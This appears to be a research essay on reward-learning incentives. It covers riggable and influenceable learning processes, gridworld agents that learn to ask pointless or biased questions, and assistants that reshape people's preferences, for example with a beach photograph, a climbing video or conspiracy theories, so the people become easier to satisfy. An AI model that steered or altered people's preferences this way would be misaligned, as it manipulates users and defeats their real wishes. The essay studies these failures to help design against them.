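V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

Here ξ (xi) is the agent's prior over environments, and an environment μ (mu) specifies what the agent will observe after each action. The policy affects this score by changing how well the agent does on a given reward function, which is what we want, but it can also affect the score by changing which reward function the agent learns.

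A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to learn. More exactly, from any point in the history, the average

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

has to be the same for every policy. (This is an average of the reward functions themselves, such as "half sea, half mountains", and not of the scores they give.) If some policy changes it, the process is riggable. The face-value rule is riggable because the average is 50% sea after the neutral question and 95% sea after the leading one.

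A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's actions merely help it find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be some distribution η (eta) over reward functions for each environment such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

An assistant that treats θ as a fixed fact about the person, and updates on answers by Bayes' rule, meets this condition.

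Ryan Carey, commenting on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested an analogy with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, which might still help some patients and harm others, while an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on anyone.

These tests can give counterintuitive results. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI immediately asks a random guard and believes the answer, it is learning a fact it cannot change, although possibly not the fact we care about. If it first works out which guard is truthful, and commits to an answer only when it is sure, it is being more careful, but the process is riggable. When the AI can see that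 the truthful guard is about to say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or seize the guard and force a different answer.

### The child who asks one parent

The main example in *Pitfalls* is a child choosing whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its own reward function. Banking is easier, so it gives a reward of 10 to a child who has adopted the banker's reward function, while a child who has adopted the doctor's gets only 1. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

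If the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable. The parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and either of them can reveal it.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain that banking is right. Since the child could be in this world, banking must be right in it. By the same argument, if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", medicine must be right in it. No fixed fact about this world can make both true, so the child's choice of parent determines which career is right, although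 the child doesn't know beforehand which choice leads to which career.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

The update rule is the same in all three cases, so a designer cannot certify a rule as unriggable without considering what the agent knows. *Reward function learning* gives the example of a robot that can take instructions from an adult or from an infant who answers at random. The learning process is unriggable while the robot can't predict either answer, but becomes riggable once the robot learns what the adult will say.

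A face-value assistant could go through the same change. Suppose it has two wordings of a question, one of which gets 95% of people to say "sea" and the other 95% to say "mountains", but it doesn't know which is which. It expects to hear "sea" half the time from either wording, so it has no reason to prefer one. After reading some old conversations, it can tell them apart, and from then on it will choose the one that produces "sea", even though its learning rule and goal haven't changed.

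### What the theorems guarantee

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable. In such a process, the average reward function depends only on how likely each environment is, which the agent's future actions do not change. The result is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions.

The converse holds only in part. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, usually over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same average reward function after every history. An agent would therefore behave identically under either process. But the "facts" it learns in the new version can be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, one such construction has these rewards:

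| What the parents would say | Reward function the child is supposed to discover |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the first and third rows are equally likely, and they average to exactly the banker's reward, as required. But a parent who says "banker" doesn't mean that the child should be penalised for succeeding as a doctor. Armstrong also notes that the larger set may have to include impossible environments.

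Riggable processes can lead an agent to *sacrifice reward with certainty*, which means following a policy when some other policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the agent could learn. Suppose that the child knows the parents disagree, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 they would get after asking the father. In Shah's example, a student should start a project today whatever the deadline, but she spends the day manipulating her teacher into setting a later one, perhaps by asking, "Is the project due next week, or the week after?"

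Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that any riggable process can be relabelled so that the best policy does. Relabelling keeps the process's structure but changes the reward functions it leads to, as if "banker" and "doctor" now stood for two other careers. A particular riggable agent may still behave sensibly with the rewards it has, but the way it learns doesn't ensure that. The holiday assistant, for example, would use up as much as 1.8 of the person's patience to ask the leading question instead of the neutral one, on top of the 1.5 the person loses from the worse booking.

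### Unriggable but reversible

An agent can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn in an unriggable process, but it can still gain by influencing which one it learns in which situation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets the reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

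The swap changes the circumstances in which the agent gets each reward, but not how often it gets it. A booking form could have the same effect. Suppose half of all customers travel in summer and half in winter. To customers who want them, a sea trip is worth 10 in summer and 2 in winter, and a mountain trip is worth 6 all year. An assistant that takes answers at face value has to choose a form before it knows the dates. With a neutral form, half the customers in each season answer "sea". With a slanted form, everyone answers "sea" in summer and "mountains" in winter. Half of all answers are "sea" in both cases, so the choice of form doesn't change the average reward function. But the assistant expects 6 from the neutral form and 8 from the slanted one. If customers' wishes are evenly split and 80% of answers to the neutral form are truthful, customers actually get 4.8 from the neutral form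 and 4 from the slanted one.

Shah suspected that uninfluenceability might not rule this out, depending on the details of the definition. The partial converse supports that suspicion. Since the chess process is unriggable, some uninfluenceable process has the same average rewards, and an agent using it would also choose the swap.

A learning process can be uninfluenceable without learning anything worthwhile. *Reward function learning* lists useless examples such as never learning at all, obeying the infant, and finding out what the adult wants and doing the opposite. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* added the example of an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. The agent has nothing left to learn, so it can't manipulate its learning process, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

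### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a 4 × 3 grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and every move costs 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it asks nobody, it gives each reward function half weight.

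They trained agents with Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. For comparison, they trained a counterfactual agent that treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it has asked her. The table gives the best policy's reward in each case. "True reward" is also calculated by treating the mother's answer as correct.

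| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Its own score | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
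| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent spends four extra moves on a trip to ask the mother a pointless question. It already knows what she will say, but it gets full credit for the money only if she has said it. A face-value travel assistant would likewise interrupt someone to ask about the sea even if it could predict the answer with certainty, because a recorded "sea" raises its score from 5 to 10.

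In the second case, the agent refuses to ask. Without asking, it counts the money at half its value and expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asks either parent, it will have to settle for the stethoscope. The holiday assistant would likewise book the sea without asking, for an expected 5, if a mountain trip were worth 4 instead of 6, it expected to hear "mountains", and it had no leading question available.

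When all four combinations are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. His answer disagrees with the mother's half the time, and the agent then earns −0.3, which lowers its average true reward to 2.45. This figure depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If both parents' answers were equally good, asking the father would simply save two moves.

These cases were chosen to show particular failures, and the best policies can be worked out by hand. The runs also show that a standard learning algorithm finds these policies without being instructed to manipulate anyone. They don't show how often larger systems would find similar policies.

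### Which real systems resemble the face-value rule?

A training method resembles the face-value rule if it interprets feedback without accounting for how the system obtained it, and rewards the system based on that interpretation. Shah thought most reward-learning set-ups of 2020 could produce this kind of behaviour with powerful enough optimisers.

Whether a way of learning rewards steering also depends on which actions are available. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong describes a forum bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can only send one fixed message asking for the password, it cannot rig anything, but if it can send any message, it does best by telling every user the password and then letting them in. Assistants built on language models can also phrase their questions in any way, so a rule that was safe with a fixed questionnaire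 may not be safe with them.

TAMER, a 2009 method for training agents with human feedback, comes close to the face-value rule. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as replacing the task reward entirely, since the agent picks the actions that it predicts will get the best feedback. The agent therefore favours questions that please the trainer, whether or not they help with the task. A later method, COACH, starts from the finding that people's feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving, and treats praise as a sign that an action was better than the agent's usual ones. This corrects for one way the agent affects its feedback, but it would not correct for an agent that persuaded its trainer to approve.

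Reinforcement learning from human feedback prevents some kinds of steering but can reward others. In its basic form, people compare outputs, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and the system learns to score well on the reward model. The system cannot influence this reward model, because people gave their judgements before the system's training began. But the reward model treats their judgements as correct, so the system can still get a high score for a conversation in which it would have persuaded a rater to approve.

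Developers often repeat the process, and *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes iterative versions that keep updating the reward model with feedback on the optimised system. What the system does in one round can affect what the next reward model learns. This makes the learning process riggable but doesn't necessarily give the system an incentive to rig it. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* pointed out that an agent can choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only after seeing the result. Such an agent gains nothing from changing its future estimate. The commenter thought the early version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* worked this way.

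This solution has a drawback for an assistant that has to choose its own questions. If the holiday assistant judges everything by its current estimate and ignores what it might learn, booking the sea is worth 5 whether or not it asks first. It therefore has no reason to ask any question, leading or neutral, and someone has to add a separate rule for when to ask.

The incentive to steer returns if developers reward a system for feedback it receives after talking to the person. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed something like this for future agents. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the system would keep adjusting its reward function in response, with user feedback as the top-level goal. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes the proposal and argues that it won't work. An assistant trained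 this way could raise its score by finding out what people want, or by getting them to want, or say they want, something easy to provide. Whether it does the second depends on how the system interprets reports of satisfaction, which the quoted passage doesn't specify.

Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it is running will be riggable, so a designer who wants an unriggable one has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong was willing to accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and suggested that researchers look for ways to measure and limit it.

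## What changes if a question alters what the person wants?

If an assistant steers a person's answers because it takes them at face value, a designer can stop this by making it interpret the answers correctly. That doesn't help if the question changes what the person wants, because the answer is then true. An assistant that updates its beliefs perfectly can foresee the change, and it may have a reason to cause it if its score depends on what the person wants afterwards.

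### What the assistant learns and what it changes

Suppose the holiday assistant shows a photograph of an empty beach before asking, "Sea or mountains?" The photograph turns 90% of mountain-lovers into sea-lovers and doesn't change what sea-lovers want. People then report their current preference truthfully 80% of the time, as before.

Half of them already wanted the sea and another 45% want it after seeing the photograph, so booking the sea has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Even a person who answers "mountains" now wants the sea with a probability of about 0.83, so the assistant books the sea for everyone. These bookings are worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5 when judged by what people wanted before they saw the photograph, the same as if the assistant had asked nothing. The neutral question leads to 6.4 by either standard. The assistant will therefore show the photograph if it serves the later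 preference and ask the neutral question if it serves the earlier one.

We can split the gain into what the assistant changes and what it learns. Let b be its belief before it does anything, and let b′ be its belief about what the person wants once they have seen the photograph but not yet answered. If later preferences count, the gain over asking nothing is:

change: V(b′) − V(b)

learning: Σ_y p(y) V(b′_y) − V(b′)

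For the photograph, V(b′) is 9.5 and V(b) is 5, so the change is worth 4.5. Learning adds nothing, because no answer would alter the booking. For the neutral question, b′ equals b, so the whole gain of 1.4 comes from learning. A weaker photograph, which converts only 20% of mountain-lovers, produces both kinds of gain.

| Question | Share who want the sea afterwards | Gain from change | Gain from learning | Expected payoff, later preference | Expected payoff, earlier preference |
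|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 0 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Weak photograph | 60% | 1 | 0.72 | 6.72 | 6.04 |
| Strong photograph | 95% | 4.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 5 |

The proof that free information never hurts still applies to the learning term, which cannot be negative, but not to the change term. An assistant that adds the two terms will therefore accept a less informative question if it makes the person sufficiently easier to satisfy. Once a photograph converts more than about 41% of mountain-lovers, the assistant makes the same booking whatever the person answers.

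The assistant may have an incentive to show the photograph even if it has nothing to learn. If it is certain that someone wants the mountains, it expects 6 from booking them, but 0.9 × 10 = 9 from showing the strong photograph and then booking the sea. The incentive would remain even if both trips were worth 10. The neutral question would lead to an expected 8, while a photograph that converted 90% of either group to the other's preference would lead to 9.5, because the person would be easier to predict.

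An assistant that serves the earlier preference gains nothing from the change and loses evidence, because converted mountain-lovers now answer like sea-lovers. For this assistant, the photograph only garbles the answers to the neutral question, so by Blackwell's result the question with the photograph can't be worth more than the neutral one.

### Armstrong's window

Armstrong gave an even simpler example, in which nobody has to answer a question. An AI shares a room with a person and assumes that the person's actions reveal their true reward function. The window is closed. The person values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. The AI can suggest opening the window or keeping it shut, but it can also suggest that the person watch a video about mountain climbing or look up the local pollution figures.

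The video makes the person think about fresh air. They come to value an open window at 4, and they open it. The pollution figures frighten them irrationally, and they then value a closed window at 3.

| What the AI suggests | Window afterwards | Value to the person as they are now | Value to the person as they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the window | Open | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping it shut | Closed | 2 | 2 |
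| Watching the climbing video | Open | 4 | 1 |
| Looking up the pollution | Closed | 3 | 2 |

The AI scores highest by suggesting the video. It doesn't need to know these values exactly, as long as it has a reasonable estimate of how the person will react. Compared with keeping the window shut, the video scores 1 lower by the person's original values, but the change in their values then adds 3. Looking up the pollution doesn't change the window's position, so the extra 1 it scores comes entirely from frightening the person.

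The video and the pollution figures lead to opposite results, but the person endorses whichever result they get, so asking them afterwards whether they are happy with the window would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

### Could the AI recognise the video as a distortion?

Armstrong reports that some people he discussed such cases with, including the researchers Jan Leike and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, tended not to see a major problem. As he understood their argument, the AI is trying to find the true reward function, so it should avoid interfering with the person's feedback, and especially with their values. It should recognize that the video produced the 4 and keep using the 1.

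His answer starts with what counts as the same outcome. A room in which someone has just watched a climbing video differs in many small ways from one in which they haven't, and the AI is still learning which of those differences matter to people. So where we see one outcome, "the window is open", that the person values differently after the video, the AI could equally conclude that there are two outcomes and that the person prefers one of them.

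To call the video a distortion, the AI needs a theory of how the person's true values combine with their biases to produce their behaviour. Armstrong compares three such theories:

- People have no biases. The person really does value the open window at 4 after the video, and manipulation doesn't exist.
- The video biases people. The open window is still worth 1, and the person now acts as though it were worth more.
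- People's actions reveal nothing about windows. The person preferred the window open all along and was too biased to show it.

We would like the AI to settle on the theory that the video biases people. Armstrong thinks all three theories are false, because people have no complete reward function for the AI to find, and that a thorough investigation would only confuse the AI further. *The Specification Trap* reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" that the AI in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist.

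Even if a true reward function does exist, behaviour alone won't identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is their reward function, and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases included. The AI sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two, such as one that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Three of the possible explanations are especially simple:

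| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always behaves this way, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person actually takes, 0 for the rest |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person actually takes, 0 for the rest |

Someone who opens the window after the video could be indifferent to doing so, getting exactly what they want, or doing what they like least. More observation would not show which is true, because the argument already assumes the AI can predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

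Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do with this kind of ambiguity, makes things worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The three explanations in the table need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of someone's biases and values needs a longer program. The realistic account also has a counterpart with the opposite reward function that is about as simple. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that it could not get from observing behaviour.

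Later work tries to provide the missing information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known or people can label them, then training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For the window, someone would first have to decide whether the right label is 1 or 4. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) asks whether a user's biases can be identified from behaviour at all. It adapts techniques for corrupting a learner's rewards into a diagnostic tool for learning people's preferences, so an assistant that used it would be influencing people to find out how they respond to influence.

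I think Armstrong's argument is right about labels but weaker as an argument that the AI must manipulate people.

An AI could show the video to a random half of a group and learn how many more people then wanted the window open, but this experiment would not establish whether the video had misled those people or taught them something. A designer can instead decide in advance that the preference that counts is the one the person had before the AI did anything. This is a short normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It also underlies Christiano's reply to Armstrong, in which preferences exist before the agent acts. The drawback is that the AI must then disregard changes of mind that the person would welcome.

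### One preference that depends on what happens

An assistant could treat the person as having had a single, more complicated preference from the start, instead of separating values from biases. Armstrong worked out this idea in the notation of the assistance game.

In his version, the game opens in a state where nobody earns any reward and the robot's action has no effect on which state comes next. The robot's opening action therefore looks irrelevant. One of the available actions, however, manipulates the person, perhaps through trickery, drugs or effective propaganda. Let I′ be 1 if the robot takes that action and 0 if it doesn't. The person then follows this compound policy:

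π = I′ π′ + (1 − I′) π₀

Here π₀ is the best policy for someone who wants θ, and π′ is the best policy for someone who wants θ′. The robot may not know θ or θ′, but it knows the person well enough to predict that manipulation will switch them from π₀ to π′.

In general, no single θ in the standard game produces such a policy, because rewards in that game depend on the current state and actions, whereas the compound policy depends on what the robot did at the start. The robot could treat the policy as partly irrational, but it would then need normative assumptions that it cannot learn from behaviour. Armstrong adds that a robot able to classify all its own manipulative actions would not have had this problem.

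The alternative is to let rewards depend on the whole history of the game. A preference θ″ then exists that explains everything the person does:

R(θ″) = I′ R(θ′) + (1 − I′) R(θ)

If someone prefers the mountains but would prefer the sea after seeing the photograph, their θ″ is "the sea if you show me the photograph, the mountains if you don't". On this reading, the person is perfectly rational and the photograph changes nothing about them. The assistant only learns about θ″, so the learning process is technically uninfluenceable.

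Armstrong has three objections. The simplest is that the account is false, because the person knows θ, not θ″. He also points out that the robot still chooses the person's goal in practice. With the convertible mountain-lover, it can earn 10 by showing the photograph and only 6 by not showing it.

His remaining objection is that behaviour does not determine the scale of the two halves. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose we halve every reward that follows the photograph. The converted traveller still chooses the sea, but the sea trip is now worth 5, so the assistant would rather leave them alone and get 6. Two assistants could therefore agree on everything the person will do but disagree about whether to show the photograph, because they started with different priors about scale.

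A designer could fix this by choosing the scale so that the two halves are worth the same on average, which would give the robot no reason to prefer either. But the robot must first know which preferences are compound, and Armstrong doubts that it can. If another compound preference, θ‴, is defined as θ after manipulation and θ′ without it, then the ordinary preference θ is itself a compound, because it matches θ‴ after manipulation and θ″ without it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with the invented colour "grue", which is no more artificial than "green" to someone who starts from a different vocabulary. Favouring simple explanations might help the robot, but it could also mislead it, because someone forcibly injected with heroin resembles an opioid maximiser, which is much easier to describe than a real human being.

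The person could also tell the assistant which goal they would rather keep. A complete preference over histories would include their attitude to being shown the photograph, and an assistant that knew this attitude could respect it. Choices made after seeing the photograph don't reveal this attitude, since a traveller who resents the persuasion and one who enjoyed it may both pick the sea. As Armstrong notes, the person would have to state their attitude beforehand, so they would need to know that manipulation is possible and have some way to object.

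### A model in which preferences can change

Armstrong suspected that the assistance game was not flexible enough to represent manipulation. Both players see the state of the world, but the robot can't see what the person wants, so the person's mind is not part of that state. A better model would need a separate mental state for the person that the robot's actions could alter.

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues has such a state. It consists of:

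M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions open to the AI, and Θ is the set of mental states the person might be in. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and mental state. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can evaluate any event, including events that happen while the person is in another mental state. A mountain-lover can therefore judge the holiday they would get if the photograph changed what they want.

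Carroll and colleagues make the generous assumption that the AI already knows all the reward functions and how its actions change them. This lets them show that a difficulty remains even when the AI has nothing left to learn. In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values the AI doing nothing at 10 per step and showing him conspiracy theories at −100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing them at 100 and the AI doing nothing at −100. The natural Bob wants the AI never to show them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he were to stop being one.

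They call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The holiday example is also ambiguous, because sea-lovers and mountain-lovers want different bookings and the photograph can turn one into the other.

A designer who makes θ part of the world state and writes a single reward function that depends on it must still decide whose evaluation that function uses at each moment. The obvious choice is the person's current one, which gives *real-time reward*, the sum of each moment's reward as judged by the person at that moment. There are other options, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight.

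The mathematics can't show which answer is right, either. Another of their examples has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, but the AI is a personal trainer. Diana is tired and doesn't want it to nudge her into exercising. Once it has, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. The beach photograph could also be interpreted in two ways. It might accurately correct a mountain-lover's false idea of what beaches are like, or someone might have retouched it, and the 90% and the 9.5 would be the same either way.

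### Influence compared with inaction

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's policy with one that always does nothing. The person's preferences may still change under that policy, and the *natural reward evolution* is the set of probabilities of the different paths those preferences could take. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

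In the holiday example, half of all people want the sea whether the assistant does nothing or asks the neutral question. Showing the photograph raises the share to 95%, so it counts as influence. If the objective uses people's later preferences, showing the photograph is the best policy, so the objective creates an incentive for influence. There is no such incentive if it uses their earlier preferences, because the neutral question is then best.

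This definition also covers accidental influence. If developers rewarded an AI only for acting at random, and its random actions happened to change people's preferences, this would count as an incentive for influence even though the change didn't improve the AI's score. The authors chose the broad definition deliberately because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless.

Comparing everything with inaction is also awkward for an assistant whose job is to ask questions. Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of research in psychology and economics in *Constructive Alignment* to argue that people often construct their preferences while answering, so asking is itself an intervention. If someone had no settled preference between the sea and the mountains until the assistant asked, even the neutral question would count as influence. That description seems correct, but it doesn't help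 a designer much in deciding which questions to avoid.

### Longer horizons

The photograph increases the AI's reward within a single booking. Other kinds of influence reduce the reward at first, and whether they are worthwhile depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its rewards. With Bob, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he judges it before it has changed him, and each one after that scores 100.

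| Horizon | Real-time reward from doing nothing | Real-time reward from always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, an AI that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the person has two possible reward functions, there are finitely many states and actions, and the outcome of every action is certain. The AI can change the person from the first reward function to the second, but nothing can change them back. If the long-run average of real-time reward per step that the AI can get after changing the person is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best it can get by never changing them, then for any long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

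The proof works because the AI can reach the changed state in a limited number of steps. The reward it loses on the way is therefore limited, while the extra reward it gains afterwards keeps accumulating. Suppose a travel assistant books one holiday a year for someone who loves the mountains, and receives a reward of 6 each time. It could instead spend the first year persuading the person to prefer the sea, which makes them miserable and gives a reward of −20, and then book the sea for a reward of 10 every year after that. Persuasion earns less in total than leaving the person alone over seven years (40 against 42), but more over eight (50 against 48).

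The theorem applies only if the changed person is easier to satisfy in the long run, so it doesn't imply that long horizons always lead to influence. Short horizons can lead to influence too. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait raises a user's reward immediately but leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations, so a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses it and one that looks further ahead does not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons. They also construct a case in which influence is impossible with a horizon of 1, possible but not worthwhile from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16 onwards.

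It can be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. A recommender might choose one item at a time by predicting how long the user will stay. If its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy a long-horizon planner would choose. An assistant that picks one question at a time by predicting the user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation could do the same.

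Real-time reward can also favour influence that the person never wants. In another example, someone in their natural state values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so they prefer inaction in both states. Over three steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences them, against the wishes of both their earlier and later selves.

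It does so because it treats 25 from the influenced person as worth five times as much as 5 from the natural one. This is the problem of scale that Armstrong found in compound preferences. In the holiday example, halving all the sea-lover's rewards makes a sea trip worth 5. Converting 90% of mountain-lovers then gives 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, while converting 90% of sea-lovers gives 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The assistant would therefore push people towards the mountains, although sea-lovers and mountain-lovers would make the same choices as before.

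### Preferences that respond to the game

None of this shows how well an assistant could learn to help someone whose preferences keep changing. The 63% guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues holds only if all the preferences are fixed before play begins. In an appendix, they prove that learning can fail badly if each preference can depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

The proof uses a game in which the assistant earns 1 for correctly naming the person's current preference and 0 otherwise. The person can only send a signal, and there is one fewer signal than there are possible preferences. For example, if the possible preferences are the sea, the mountains and a city, the person might only be able to nod or shake their head.

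With hindsight, a fixed code does fairly well in this game. One of the three destinations must have come up in at most a third of the rounds, so a code that ignores that destination and gives each of the other two its own signal is right at least two thirds of the time.

The person and the assistant have to find a code as they go, and they make any random choices independently of each other. In every round, there is at least one destination that the assistant will name correctly at most half the time. If it would name both the sea and the mountains correctly more than half the time, each must have a signal that the assistant interprets as that destination more than half the time. These must be different signals, and there are only two, so whichever one the person sends for the city, the assistant will name the city less than half the time. Nature can work out which destination is hardest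 to communicate in each round and choose it.

The pair therefore earns at most 1/2 per round, compared with at least 2/3 for the best fixed code. The shortfall stays at least 1/6 per round however long they play. With M signals and more than M preferences, it is at least (M − 1)/(2M + 2) per round, which approaches 1/2 as M grows. These shortfalls are relative to the full earnings of the best fixed code. If the pair is instead compared with 63% of those earnings, which is what the algorithms guarantee, the same argument gives a shortfall only if there are at least five preferences.

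The proof treats nature as an opponent that picks whichever preference will cause the most trouble. A person who reacts to a beach photograph is much more predictable, and the assistant would be pushing them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond to the game, but it leaves open whether an assistant could learn to help people whose preferences respond in regular ways.

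Even if it could, this kind of guarantee would not prevent steering. It compares the pair's reward with what the best fixed strategies would have earned on the preferences that actually occurred. If the assistant makes a traveller prefer the sea in the first round and books seaside trips from then on, nearly all the preferences that occur are for the sea, and no fixed strategy could have earned much more.

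## Does choosing questions for information alone avoid the problem?

Much of the problem arises because a sea trip is worth 10 and a mountain trip only 6. One remedy is for the assistant to ignore these payoffs when choosing questions and use them only when booking the trip. It would choose questions by information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty, measured in bits.

### An assistant paid in bits

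An assistant that chooses questions for information alone has no reason to prefer one answer to the other. In the earlier example, 40% of people were careless and gave whichever answer the wording leaned towards. Leaning towards the sea had a value of 1.8, and leaning towards the mountains had a value of 1.0. But either slant gains about 0.40 bits of information, compared with 0.28 bits for the neutral wording. The assistant would therefore still slant its question, but it could choose the direction at random.

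Even the face-value rule becomes less dangerous. An assistant that believes whatever it hears ends up certain after either answer, so it gains 1 bit from either the neutral question or the leading one. It would also gain 1 bit by having the person toss a coin and read out the result. The assistant therefore no longer has a reason to steer the answer, but it also has no reason to choose a good question.

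*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports a related argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with the output of a program it supplies. Agents that seek correct predictions will use the box, because its output is easier to predict than the world, but agents that seek knowledge will not consistently use it, since they may have little to learn from their own program.

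This protection fails if the assistant predicts answers with one model and interprets them with another. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants the sea. It correctly predicts that 95% of people will say "sea" to the leading question, but treats each answer as 80% reliable. Hearing "sea" then lowers its uncertainty by 0.42 bits, and hearing "mountains" raises it by 0.07. It therefore expects to gain 0.40 bits from the leading question and 0.24 from the neutral one, so it asks the leading question and steers people towards what it already believes.

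Which answer the assistant steers people towards depends on how the designer writes the formula for information gain. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, give two standard versions, the expected fall in uncertainty and the expected distance the belief moves. These are equal for an agent with one consistent model. For the inconsistent assistant, the second version values "mountains" at 0.34 bits and "sea" at 0.17, so the assistant would steer people towards "mountains", the answer it finds surprising.

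### Information about which preference?

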